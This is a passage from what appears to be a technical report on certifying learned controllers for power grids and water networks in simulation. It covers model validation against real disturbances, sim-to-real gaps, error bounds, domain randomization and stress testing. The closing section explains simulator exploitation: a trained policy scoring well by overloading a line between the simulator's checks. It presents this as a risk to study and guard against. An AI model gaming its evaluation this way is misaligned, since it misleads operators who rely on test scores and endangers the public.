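All of this evidence comes from power grids, and its percentages do not apply to water, wastewater or telecoms. The same method can still be used in those sectors. For example, a water utility can replay a burst main, and a network operator can replay a failed link.

Some of the causes of error in power grid models could well affect models of pipe and data networks too. A repair crew may close a valve and forget to record it, much as a protection setting can go unrecorded, and routers receive firmware updates just as inverters do. A network twin that reads each device's configuration directly, as Forward's does, avoids many transcription errors, but it still has to predict how much traffic customers will send after a failure.

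A model that joins several sectors needs its own check, for the same reason a grid model does. The power and water models could each pass a replay while the link between them, such as how long a pumping station runs on its backup supply, remained untested. To test the link, engineers need recordings from both systems during an event that affected both. A developer who wants to certify a pump controller should produce replays from water systems, because the record of power grid models, good or bad, is little evidence of how accurate water models are.

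### Do models improve after each event?

Engineers correct their models after each failure, so the record of old models may understate the quality of present ones, and there is good evidence that it does. Silverstein and colleagues report that WECC now does a formal validation study of every major disturbance. After one study failed to reproduce the grid's frequency, WECC recommended a better model of turbine controls. After others missed the slow voltage recovery caused by stalled air conditioners, it improved its load models.

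The argument for relying on models is strongest for individual plants. Bonneville built a model of the 1,100-megawatt Columbia nuclear plant from four disturbances, then verified and recalibrated it with ten later ones. The later events are better evidence than the original four, although each recalibration made them less independent as tests. Bonneville's model of the Grand Coulee hydroelectric plant provided clearer evidence in 2009, when it correctly described how the plant would behave if it were working properly. The real plant responded differently to a swing, so engineers suspected that a stabiliser had failed, and the plant's operator confirmed that it had.

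Whole-grid models have done less well. When Arizona lost 1,700 megawatts of generation in July 2012, the model of the western grid could not closely predict the frequency. Engineers got a closer match after recalibrating the model with recordings of the event. Less than a year later, fires in southern California caused repeated faults on the Pacific HVDC link, and an automatic scheme disconnected generators in the Northwest. WECC's *Model Validation and System Performance Analysis for PDCI RAS Event* (2014) compares the simulation of that event with the recordings.

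The simulator got the initial drop in frequency about right and came close on the frequency of the main swing, predicting 0.414 cycles per second when the actual figure was 0.39. However, it predicted too strong a recovery. In 1996, the model had also overestimated how much generators would raise their output after a loss of power. This time the engineers marked more plants as unable to raise their output, but that made little difference.

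Some of the mistakes were more basic. Several simulated generators became unstable during the first runs because of a wrong setting. In one case, the setting was probably wrong because two simulation programs use opposite signs for the same quantity. Engineers had also identified errors after the July 2012 event, but not all of the corrections had been made in the shared model.

Before the 1996 outage, too, engineers had reported every technical problem behind it to the western council in earlier years, Hauer and Dagle found. The council then lost its "collective memory" of these problems as member utilities cut their planning staff. For inverters, NERC had published ten major event reports and four lower-level alerts by May 2025, and found that plant owners were not carrying out its voluntary recommendations. Ignoring its Level 3 alert carries no penalty either. In Texas, ERCOT reports that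 every ride-through failure in 2025 stayed below 500 megawatts. That is encouraging about the plants, but it does not show whether any model predicted the failures.

Even correcting every copy of the model may not help predict the next event. Engineers can often match a recording with several different combinations of settings, and those combinations may give different results for another fault. The grid will also have gained new plants and new kinds of load by the time that fault occurs. Reproducing an event after tuning shows that the model can represent it, which the 1996 database could not do, but showing that the model can predict events requires testing it on one that was not used in the tuning.

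The operator of the regional grid could ask the developer to replay each new disturbance in the simulator before anyone changes a setting, and to keep the result whether it is good or bad. A simulator that came close on eight of its last ten disturbances in this test would deserve more trust than one that reproduced all ten after tuning. Most of the ten would be fairly mild, though, because severe disturbances are rare.

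## The gap between simulated and real performance

Even a simulator that closely matches the real system on most disturbances has some error on every one. Certifying a controller in simulation therefore depends on the second premise, that small simulator errors have only small effects on the controller's performance. This premise holds well for some systems and fails badly for others, and the size of the errors alone is not enough to tell which.

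### What the gap measures

The sim-to-real gap of a policy π is its expected return in the simulator minus its expected return on the real system:

G(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

Here J is the average total reward that the controller is trained to maximise. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) uses this signed difference, while *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses its absolute value. The sign matters for certification because only a positive gap means the controller did better in the simulator than it will in service.

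If the operator of the regional grid scores each emergency 1 when it ends safely and 0 when it does not, J is the success rate. A controller that succeeds in 99.9 per cent of simulated emergencies but 97 per cent of real ones then has a gap of 2.9 percentage points. Training rewards usually combine safety with operating cost, so savings on ordinary days could hide extra failures on the real system. The operator should measure the gap in safety separately.

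Aljalbout and colleagues also distinguish this gap in performance from the differences between the simulated and real systems. They argue that a simulator need not be exact, because a robust policy can perform equally well in simulation and in reality.

### Where the gap comes from

A simulator can have the wrong value for a parameter, such as the impedance of a line (its opposition to alternating current). It can also lack a mechanism, as the 1996 model of the western grid lacked automatic generation control. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for robots. Engineers can often correct a wrong parameter by fitting the model to measurements, but adjusting the existing parameters cannot add a missing mechanism.

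Delays and the limits of physical equipment also contribute to the gap. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that communication in a simulator is nearly perfect, while real messages can arrive late or not at all. Simulated actuators often respond instantly, but real ones lag, stick and have limits on how far and how fast they can move. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) give a small example from their test of a learned controller on a heat pump in an Indiana house. The controller chose how much electrical power to use, but the equipment accepted only a thermostat setting, and a large jump in that setting would have switched on an inefficient backup heater.

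Simulators commonly represent sensor noise as random scatter of a fixed size, but real sensor errors can depend on temperature and persist from one reading to the next. Equipment also drifts. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) lists temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling as causes of drift in particle accelerators, whose simulators stay the same. The layout of a network also changes whenever a crew takes a line out for maintenance or closes a valve, so a controller may have to operate a network it never trained on.

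### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the gap between simulated and real performance. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a tighter bound.

The lemma assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes that, for every state of the system, the L1 distance between the simulator's probabilities for the next state and the real ones is at most some number ε. The L1 distance is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. For example, if the real system stays safe with probability 0.999 and fails with probability 0.001, while the simulator's probabilities are 1 and 0, the distance is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

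If the simulator also gets the rewards right, then over H steps without discounting:

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ ε × H(H − 1)/4

The limit grows roughly with the square of H, because an error at one step can affect the reward at every later step. With a discount factor γ and no fixed end, the limit is γε/(2(1 − γ)²). For ε = 0.002 and γ = 0.99, this is 9.9, out of a maximum return of 100.

Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma overstates the error on long horizons. It assumes the simulator's error can grow by ε at every step, even after the simulated and real distributions no longer overlap. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, which is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ after t steps. Their limit on the error over H steps is H − (2/ε)(1 − (1 − ε/2)ᴴ). The table gives both limits for ε = 0.002.

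| Steps (and maximum return) | Original limit on the gap | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 4.79 |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 367.7 |
| 10,000 | 49,995 | 9,000 |

A voltage controller that acts once a minute and earns 1 for each minute within limits takes a thousand steps in about 17 hours. A simulator that misplaces a thousandth of the probability at each step could overstate the time within limits by 368 minutes, more than a third of the run. Over 10,000 steps, the original bound on the gap is five times the largest possible return, which is too loose to be informative.

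These are worst cases. Lobel and Parr prove that their limit is exact by constructing a system with a good state and a bad one. In one model the system always stays in the good state, and in the other it slips into the bad state with probability ε/2 at each step and never returns. The gap reaches the limit only because the system earns no reward after the first slip. If the voltage controller could correct each slip a minute later, the expected loss over 1,000 minutes would be about one minute instead of 368.

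The lemma is also hard to apply to a physical simulator, because the L1 distance counts a slightly wrong prediction as completely wrong. If a simulator predicts exactly 980 amperes and the true current is exactly 981, the distance is 2, the largest possible value. Other researchers have derived limits that account for the distance between the predicted and real states, but using them still requires knowing the largest error across all states, including those the real system has never been in. The lemma is more useful for explaining how errors compound than for calculating a safety margin.

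### Errors that controllers tolerated

Experiments are more encouraging, at least for errors in a grid model's parameters. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues worked with ISO New England, which operates the grid in the north-eastern United States. They trained voltage controllers on deliberately faulty grid models and tested them on accurate ones. The faults were an 8 per cent impedance error on one line, a 20 per cent error on one line, and random errors of up to 20 per cent either way on every line. They used standard test grids with 14 and 200 connection points, and ran 10,000 training episodes and 5,000 test episodes.

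On the larger grid, controllers trained on faulty models did nearly as well as one trained on the exact model, and typically corrected the voltage with a single action. The model errors had more effect when the controllers also had to reduce power losses.

The team then trained a controller on a simplified version of ISO New England's own model, with about 1,200 connection points, varying the layout by disconnecting lines in 20 different ways. In 5,000 further tests, the controller cleared every voltage violation in one step, but those tests covered only ten new combinations of outages. In the earlier layout tests, disconnecting a line sometimes cleared the violation before the controller acted.

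In every test, Shi and colleagues used a second, more accurate simulator in place of the real grid, so their evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that such controllers are suitable for real grids. The only errors they introduced were incorrect parameters, so the controllers never had to cope with a missing mechanism, such as solar plants that disconnect when the voltage dips.

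*How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, reports a study of heating controllers in a real test house, led by Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard. The researchers built four models of the house with different insulation and air leakage, giving rates of heat loss that differed from one another by roughly 30 per cent. They trained controllers on each model, then ran them in simulation and in the house. All the controllers kept the temperature within 1°C of the target in both settings, although they had learned different strategies.

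Other simulator-trained controllers have worked in real buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* reports on one that trained on a simplified model and then ran a building's cooling for two months. It controlled the temperature 68 per cent better than the best rule-based controller, without using more energy. But such tests are still rare. The same review cites a survey in which only 11 per cent of studies of learned building control included a test in a real building. Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days of earlier field tests in homes, 40 of them with controllers trained in simulators. Researchers may also be less likely to test a controller in a real building if it looks unpromising, or to publish a disappointing result.

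### Errors that controllers did not tolerate

An earlier-stage experiment by the same Columbia researchers went less well. In *Evaluating Reduced Order Models for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kerr and Howard trained controllers on four simplified models of a commercial building, then tested each controller for a week on a detailed simulator. The fullest model represented the outside walls, roof, floor and inside walls separately, and each simpler model left out more of them. Only the controller trained on the fullest model learned an adequate strategy, though it still let the temperature drift outside the intended range. The others left the building consistently too hot or too cold because their models represented its thermal mass (its capacity to store heat) poorly.

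The real test house also had more thermal mass than its models assumed, and its controllers still worked adequately. The two experiments therefore do not cleanly compare wrong parameters with missing mechanisms. They do suggest that a model with the wrong amount of heat storage can still be useful for training if it represents the storage reasonably well. However, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, who built a large set of simulated buildings to test how well policies transfer, describe learned policies as brittle when the dynamics change.

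If a simulator omits a battery's energy losses, a controller that profits in simulation can lose money in operation, even when nothing dangerous happens. Suppose electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour at night and 25 cents in the evening. With a perfect simulated battery, the controller gains 5 cents on each kilowatt-hour it stores. If the real battery returns only 65 per cent of the energy, each kilowatt-hour bought for 20 cents replaces evening power worth 16.25 cents. The controller then loses 3.75 cents per kilowatt-hour on the same cycle.

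*Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* (Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon, 2025), from the German research institute fortiss, addresses this kind of mismatch in a small grid with solar panels, a battery and a load. During training, its method penalises actions that would lead to situations unlikely on the target system. A separate neural network, trained on records of scheduled operation, removes noise and bias from the sensor readings. The approach cut energy costs by up to 2.6 per cent when the battery's efficiency was 80 per cent, 17.5 per cent at 65 per cent and 10.2 per cent at 50 per cent, and kept voltages within safe limits. The tests used three exact efficiencies and ten random seeds, which suggests that the target was another simulation, so these savings are probably not field results.

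### Slow systems and fast ones

A controller heating a house can tolerate errors in the simulator because the temperature changes slowly and the controller can keep correcting itself. Suppose a house loses 0.4°C an hour with the heating off, and the simulator understates this by 30 per cent. After 15 minutes the prediction is wrong by 0.03°C. The controller then reads the thermometer again and adjusts.

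Suppose the simulator adds an error e at each step, and any existing error is multiplied by a before the next step. If a is below 1, the total error never exceeds e/(1 − a). With e = 0.03°C and a = 0.9, it stays below 0.3°C however long the controller runs. With the same e and a = 1, the error reaches 3°C after 100 steps. If a is above 1, even a tiny error eventually becomes large. In the last stage of the 1996 outage, each power swing was about 61 per cent larger than the one before. At that rate, a 10-megawatt error in the size of a swing grows to more than 100 megawatts after five swings, or about 20 seconds.

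The effect of a delay that the simulator left out also depends on how quickly the controller must act. Qatar's load-shedding scheme has 400 milliseconds to prevent the lines to neighbouring countries from disconnecting, so an extra half-second would make every correct decision too late. People in a heated house wouldn't notice the same delay. Data center cooling, which Google DeepMind has put under learned control, is also slow compared with the electrical side of a grid.

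The effect of model error can depend as much on the task as on the system. Shi and colleagues' controllers worked on a grid, but their simulator calculated settled voltages, not the fast swings in between, and the controllers could try again if their first action fell short. The permitted range was also wide, from 95 to 105 per cent of nominal voltage. If a line lowers the voltage by 3 per cent, a 20 per cent error in its impedance changes the result by only about 0.6 percentage points. By contrast, Columbia's laboratory warns that model accuracy may matter more when shifting a house's heating to cheaper hours, because this depends on how long the building stays warm without heating.

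Success in controlling building temperatures or settled voltages is therefore weak evidence that a controller can stop a blackout. In an emergency, margins are thin, delays matter and some actions cannot be undone, so the real system behaves more like Lobel and Parr's worst case. A policy can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors during training, which makes the problem worse.

### Training across many simulators

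Domain randomization is the most common remedy. At the start of each training episode, the software draws a new set of parameters, such as line impedances, sensor noise and delays, from a chosen range. The policy has to do well across all of them. *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the aim is for the real system to resemble one more set drawn from that range. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* cites two teams whose simulation-trained policies worked on real accelerators with little or no further training.

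Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out when domain randomization should succeed. They measure the gap differently, as the shortfall from the best possible policy for the real system. Under their conditions, this shortfall grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks over time. The policy needs a memory because it must infer from recent events which of the simulated systems the real one resembles.

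Two of those conditions are hard to meet in an emergency. The real system must be one of the simulated ones, and a policy must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited average time. Chen and colleagues prove that without the second condition, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of steps, which is the fastest rate possible. A collapsed grid may take hours to restore, long after the controller's chance to act has passed.

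Varying parameters does not add missing mechanisms either. Engineers could have tried a million sets of parameters in the 1996 model, and none would have added automatic generation control. Widening the range to be safe can also raise the limit on the shortfall. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), Chen and colleagues' limit grows with N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling N makes the limit more than eight times larger.

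Averaging a policy's scores across simulators can also hide a serious failure. A policy that fails completely in one of 100 equally likely simulators loses only 1 per cent of its average score, but if that simulator is the one that matches the real grid, the policy will fail every time it is used on the grid.

### Using field data

Engineers can use field data to narrow the gap, either by fitting the simulator's parameters to measurements and retraining the policy, or by fine-tuning the policy itself on a small amount of real experience. Fine-tuning changes the policy, so earlier test results no longer strictly apply. It also usually means letting a learned controller act on the live system before anyone has certified it.

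Fitting the simulator to recorded data is safer, but the data don't show how the building responds to actions nobody has taken. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) calibrates its simulator with data recorded under the building's existing control. *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control* (2023) checks its simulator of a two-storey building with 127 heating and cooling devices by replaying the policy that was running when the data were recorded. Neither the calibration nor the check tests the simulator on a new policy.

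Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose judging a new policy from the old one's records, without trusting the simulator. They give more weight to recorded outcomes that followed actions the new policy is more likely to take than the old one. If the old controller opened a line with probability 0.1 and the new one would open it with probability 0.9, that step gets a weight of 9. The developer can deploy the new policy only when a statistical upper limit on its average cost falls below the permitted level. A poor simulator wastes data by producing policies that fail this test, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

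The method requires the old controller to sometimes take the actions the new one would take, which is a problem for infrastructure. A hand-written rule always makes the same choice in the same situation, so its records contain nothing to reweight. Weights also multiply from step to step, so a few records can dominate the estimate. Three steps like the one above give a weight of 729. The guarantee covers average cost, not the worst event, and assumes that the real system does not change. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on two simulated robot tasks and a simple grid game, each time using a simulator in place of the real system.

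### Conformal screening

Conformal screening adds a margin for past errors to the simulator's prediction, without changing the controller's policy. Suppose a developer has run 19 controllers both in the simulator and on real equipment, and the highest real line loading exceeded the simulated one by at most 9 percentage points. If the simulator predicts that a new controller will load the worst line to 88 per cent of its rating, the screen adds 9 points to get 97. With a limit of 100 per cent, the controller passes. A controller with a predicted loading of 93 per cent would fail, because the margin would raise it to 102.

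If the new controller's error is exchangeable with the other 19, meaning that all 20 were equally likely to have come in any order, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. The method requires no assumption about why the simulator is wrong, but the past errors must have been measured against real equipment, because comparing two simulators measures only the gap between them.

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) uses conformal methods to limit how often a test wrongly approves a learned controller for an industrial process. The guarantee no longer holds if developers select among controllers before the test. A developer who trains 50 controllers and submits the one with the best simulated score has probably picked one that benefits more than most from the simulator's errors.

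It also fails when conditions change. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), on predicting which single failures would overload a grid, reviews some fixes. One reweights past cases, but it works only if engineers know how much more or less likely each kind of case has become. Another adjusts the margin as new errors arrive, which keeps the error rate near its target over the long run. Neither helps much with rare emergencies. With two emergencies a year, the regional operator would need more than nine years to collect 19 errors, and a margin that adjusts only after each failure may adjust too late.

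## Why simulation is weakest in extreme conditions

The third premise is that the test emergencies cover the conditions that matter. This premise fails if developers never simulate the emergency that later happens, or if they simulate it with a model that nobody has checked in such severe conditions. The regional operator would see the same 10,000 passes in either case.

### Range of validity and scenario coverage

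A simulator's range of validity is the set of conditions in which someone has shown that it predicts well enough. NAFEMS's *validation domain* describes it as the region spanned by the conditions in which engineers have compared the simulator with experiments. Engineers assume that the simulator's error inside that region resembles the error at neighbouring test points, but they have no such points for conditions outside it. A workshop speaker warns in the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) that confidence in a digital twin will not necessarily be uniform even inside the range.

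The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* uses falling balls to illustrate the problem. Suppose engineers have timed a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball falling from up to 60 metres, and want to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. The softball's size and density lie between those of the other balls, but nobody has tested a drop that high, and its surface may be smoother or rougher than theirs. The chapter concludes that any claim that a model is "validated" has to specify the quantity predicted, the accuracy and the conditions. A grid model that accurately predicts frequency after the loss of one power station may still be wrong about voltage after two lines fail in a heatwave.

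Scenario coverage is the share of possible events that the tests include. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single-line outages, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so 10,000 tests could include at most about 2 per cent of the pairs. Researchers usually test a sample. *UNION* (2026) presents a learned method for setting generator output as a grid's layout changes. It tests 20 line outages and up to 10 generator outages on each grid, with 1,000 patterns of demand for each outage, and acknowledges that this is not an exhaustive security check. Some benchmarks now separate routine tests from stressed ones. *PowerZooJax* (2026), for example, adds tests with higher demand, tighter line limits and less backup generation.

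Faster computers can cover more scenarios. At Brookhaven's target of a billion scenarios a day, simulating all 166 million triples at one level of demand would take about four hours. But more computing power cannot widen the range of conditions in which a simulation is valid, because that requires measurements of the real system.

### Stress tests with forced line outages

Tests in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* show how much a missing scenario can matter. The controllers trained on a simulated grid with 14 connection points. Each test ran for 200 steps unless the grid collapsed first. The table gives averages over 30 ordinary tests and 20 tests that forced a power line out of service.

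| Controller | Forced outage? | Steps survived | Peak line loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | No | 164 | 92% |
| Learned policy with safety check | No | 188 | 89% |
| Learned policy alone | Yes | 50 | 121% |
| Learned policy with safety check | Yes | 158 | 114% |
| Two-level policy with safety check | Yes | 200 | 85% |

The ordinary tests alone would have given a developer little warning of how quickly the unprotected policy failed after an outage. It helped to add a safety check, which simulates each proposed action and blocks any that would overload a line. Lines still became overloaded, presumably because the check usually leaves the grid as it is when it blocks an action, which does not relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. The two-level policy, which chooses a broad switching goal and leaves a separate layer to carry it out safely, survived every outage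 test.

These results are about scenario coverage only, because the safety check looked ahead with the same simulator that ran the tests. Its model of the grid was therefore exactly right, which it would not be in service. The study also tested the policies on a grid with 118 connection points, where even the unprotected policy survived all 200 steps. But it reports no forced outages on that grid, so this success is poor evidence of how the policies would perform in an emergency.

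### What changes in an emergency

Records of extreme conditions are scarce, even in fields with far more data than power grids. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) scored weather forecasts for most of the world's land twice a day through almost all of 2022. They found only 28 cases in which the temperature exceeded the local record for the month by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum, and some of those may have been part of the same heatwave. Nuclear engineers can reproduce some accident conditions in test rigs, but grid engineers can't build a rig that includes a region's electricity customers.

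Protection devices also act abruptly. *Simulating the stochastic dynamics and cascade failure of power networks* (2018) models a relay's action as an event that disconnects a component once the grid crosses a set boundary. Suppose a relay opens a line at 600 megawatts. The simulator predicts a flow of 590, but the real flow is 605. The error is only 15 megawatts until the relay acts, and then all 605 megawatts move to other lines. The simulated line stays in service, so the simulator is now modelling a grid with a different layout from the real one.

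Different simulators can predict different blackouts from the same initial fault. *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) compared a detailed simulator, which tracked the grid's changing state and its protection systems, with a simpler one that calculated only settled power flows. The two tended to agree early in a cascade but differed substantially later. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) found a different pattern, in which simulators agreed on long-term interactions between failures but disagreed on shorter-term ones. Neither comparison shows which simulator is closer to reality, but both show that a controller's score can depend on which simulator the developer chose.

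Equipment also behaves differently outside its normal range. An air conditioner's motor runs steadily at normal voltage, but if the voltage drops far enough, the motor stalls and draws much more current, which lowers the voltage further. Song and colleagues found that the choice of load model significantly affected the estimated risk of cascading failure. Planners in the western United States were uncertain enough about their load data to commission MEPPI's *An Analysis of the Sensitivity of WECC Grid Planning Models to Assumptions* (2016), which varied the mix of loads to see how the simulated grid responded.

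Human behavior is even harder to model. In 1996, for example, an operator cut one plant's voltage support by hand. Control rooms have procedures for emergencies, but operators may have to improvise in an unfamiliar one, and the simulator's builders have to guess what they would do.

In extreme conditions, components tend to fail together. Suppose each of two lines is out of service for one hour in 1,000. If the outages are independent, both lines are out for one hour in a million, or about one hour a century. If half of each line's outage hours come from storms that bring down both, both are out for at least one hour in 2,000, or more than four hours a year. A test generator that draws outages independently would almost never produce a double outage. Engineers also have the least data on how failures across a region affect one another. They can test a breaker on a bench and a power station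 in a staged trial, but they generally see regional failures interact only when those failures happen.

### Average accuracy and the worst hour

Suppose a simulator predicts the loading on a region's busiest line for all 8,760 hours of a year. It is wrong by 1 percentage point in every hour except the worst, during a storm, when it is wrong by 40. Its average error is 1.004 points, compared with 1.000 if it had been wrong by only 1 point during the storm too. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is still only 1.09. A second simulator that was wrong by 2 points in every hour would look about twice as bad on either measure, but it would be much better for testing an emergency controller.

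A model's average score can also understate how well it performs in extreme conditions. Two of the AI weather models that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested scored nearly 20 per cent worse than a leading physics-based system on all wind forecasts two days ahead, but better than that system on winds that exceeded the local record.

An operator should therefore ask for a separate score for extreme conditions. This score should not be based only on the hours that turned out badly, because a simulator that predicted trouble every day would do well on those hours and its false alarms would not count. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this by scoring every forecast but counting only the errors beyond the record. A grid operator could do the same with line loadings above, say, 95 per cent.

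### Controllers that leave the historical record

A learned controller can take a system outside the range in which its simulator was validated, even without a storm or fault. Suppose operators have always kept a power line below 80 per cent of its rating, but the new controller runs it at 97 per cent to save money. The recordings that engineers used to validate the simulator stop at 80 per cent, so the controller now routinely operates in conditions where nobody has checked the simulator's predictions.

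*Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) found this problem in wastewater treatment. Treatment plants blow air into their tanks to help bacteria break down pollutants. Using less air saves energy, but using too little can release nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. The researchers tested a digital twin on 27 plans that used less air and compared its results with those of a standard treatment plant simulator, which they treated as the truth. Seventeen plans were unsafe, and the twin's basic prediction classed 15 of them as safe. The safe plans saved a median of 2.4 per cent of aeration energy, while the unsafe ones saved up to about 7 per cent. A controller designed to maximise savings would therefore have tended to choose the plans that the twin was most likely to misclassify.

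### Twins that check their own predictions

The same researchers designed their twin to flag predictions that operators should not trust. It first compares the plant's recent state and the planned settings with stretches of past operation, and flags a plan that differs too much from them. It then simulates the plan in one continuous run and again in segments, split at the largest changes, such as a step in the air supply. If one version stays within the safety limit and another crosses it, the twin rejects the plan.

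The researchers replayed records from two full-scale Danish plants in shadow mode, obtaining each of the twin's verdicts before they looked at the outcome. With only the comparison to past operation, the twin approved an unsafe plan in 26.6 per cent of cases at Avedøre, near Copenhagen, and 8.3 per cent at Agtrup. With the full set of checks, the rates fell to 4.7 per cent at Avedøre and zero at Agtrup.

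The samples were small. The paper's cost figures imply that unsafe approvals fell from 17 to 3 out of 64 at Avedøre, and from 2 to none out of 24 at Agtrup. They also imply that the twin rejected 27 safe plans at Avedøre, where the simpler check rejected none. A treatment plant can usually tolerate such caution by keeping its current settings. In a grid emergency, a controller may have less than a second to act, so failing to decide can itself be dangerous.

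The replay also covers only what the two plants did, so it cannot show how well the twin evaluates new plans. Simethy and colleagues tested new plans in the standard simulator. For plans 16 steps long, the consistency check caught 93 of 187 unsafe plans that the twin had approved, and blocked 16 of 653 safe ones. For plans 24 steps long, it caught none of 194 such unsafe plans. The check also cannot detect an error that affects every run equally. For example, if the twin has no model of a failing air blower, its predictions can be consistent but wrong.

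### Physical laws and fitted parts

Unlike this twin, which learned its behaviour from plant data, many infrastructure simulators are built on physical laws that still hold in an emergency. Current divides among power lines by the same rules in a blackout as on a normal day, so a simulator can predict flows in a layout that nobody has used. A model fitted purely to data has no such basis for predictions outside the range of those data.

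Weather forecasting, where researchers can compare AI and physics-based models directly, supports this argument less than it once did. An earlier global study by Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and did worse than a physics-based model. The underestimates grew as the records became more extreme. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites another study, in which an AI model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms.

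Newer AI models, which forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single one, have done better. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' tests, all four forecast record heat and cold better than the physics-based system, although the results for wind were mixed. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the two AI models.

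Fitted models can work in conditions that break local records, but weather is a favourable case. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble conditions elsewhere in the model's training data. Record heat in Paris, for example, might be ordinary in Seville. Grid engineers have no comparable archive in which the conditions of a blackout in one region are normal in another.

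The physical argument is still sound for the parts of a model that physical laws determine, but every grid or water model also has parts that they don't determine.

| Part of the model | Power grid | Water network |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | How current divides among lines; how generators slow when demand exceeds supply | Conservation of water at each junction; how pressure changes with height |
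| Fitted to measurements | How customers' equipment responds to low voltage | Pipe friction, pump wear, leakage and demand |
| Set by people | Relay and inverter settings | Valve positions and pump cut-offs |
| Human response | Operators' emergency decisions | Operators' decisions; customers storing water before a shortage |

Models of electricity demand show how a fitted part of a simulation can fail. Suppose a town draws 100 megawatts at normal voltage. In one model, demand falls in proportion to voltage, and in another, with the square of voltage. At 98 per cent of normal voltage, the models predict 98 and 96 megawatts, a difference that everyday changes in demand could hide, so recordings from ordinary days may not show which model is right. At 70 per cent, they predict 70 and 49 megawatts, and neither allows for motors that stall. The laws of physics will give the correct flow on every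 line for whatever demand the engineer enters, even if that demand is wrong.

Many water models have a similar weakness because they treat customers' demand as fixed. This is reasonable at normal pressure, but when a large main bursts, pressure drops and taps deliver less. The model can then predict deliveries that the network could not make.

A protection relay set to open at 600 megawatts should do so in a storm as on any other day, so engineers can simulate it without extrapolating if they have the right setting. NERC's survey of inverter-based plants suggests that they often don't. Human response is the weakest part of a simulation, because no physical law describes it and few recordings of it exist.

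According to *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014), such mixed models can be used to extrapolate only if their less reliable parts stay within the range where engineers have calibrated and tested them. A grid simulator could meet this condition for a new combination of line outages if voltages stayed close to normal, but probably not during a voltage collapse. The regional operator could ask the developer to record, for each of the 10,000 tests, whether every fitted part stayed within its tested range. If 600 tests went outside it, the operator should treat passes in those tests as unproven. Those tests would probably include the most severe emergencies.

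## Controllers that exploit errors in their simulator

The fourth premise is that a controller would still get good results if someone corrected the simulator's errors. Suppose a grid simulator checks the temperature of each power line once every five minutes. A policy could overload a line for four minutes, unload it just before each check and never incur a penalty. On the real grid, the line would overheat and sag towards the trees. The premise fails whenever a controller scores well through actions that work only because the simulator is wrong, which is called simulator exploitation. Training keeps the changes that raise the reward, so this happens without any intention to deceive on the policy's part.

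### The selection effect

Even choosing the best of several finished policies inflates the score. Suppose a developer has 100 policies that would each succeed in 95 per cent of real emergencies. The simulator's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. On average, the largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 percentage points. If the developer submits the policy with the highest score, its expected score is therefore about 97.5 per cent, which implies a failure rate of 2.5 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent.

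The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, averaging 1.5 standard deviations for 10 policies, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. Real policies also differ in quality. If their true success rates vary as much as the simulator's errors, about half of the winner's lead over the average is genuine. It is then still sensible to pick the top scorer, but its score is too high.

Gradient-based training searches much harder than this. The algorithm estimates whether a small increase in each adjustable number in the neural network would raise the simulated reward. It then changes all the numbers at once and repeats this thousands of times. Each change follows the slope of the simulated reward, which is the slope of the true reward plus the slope of the simulator's error.

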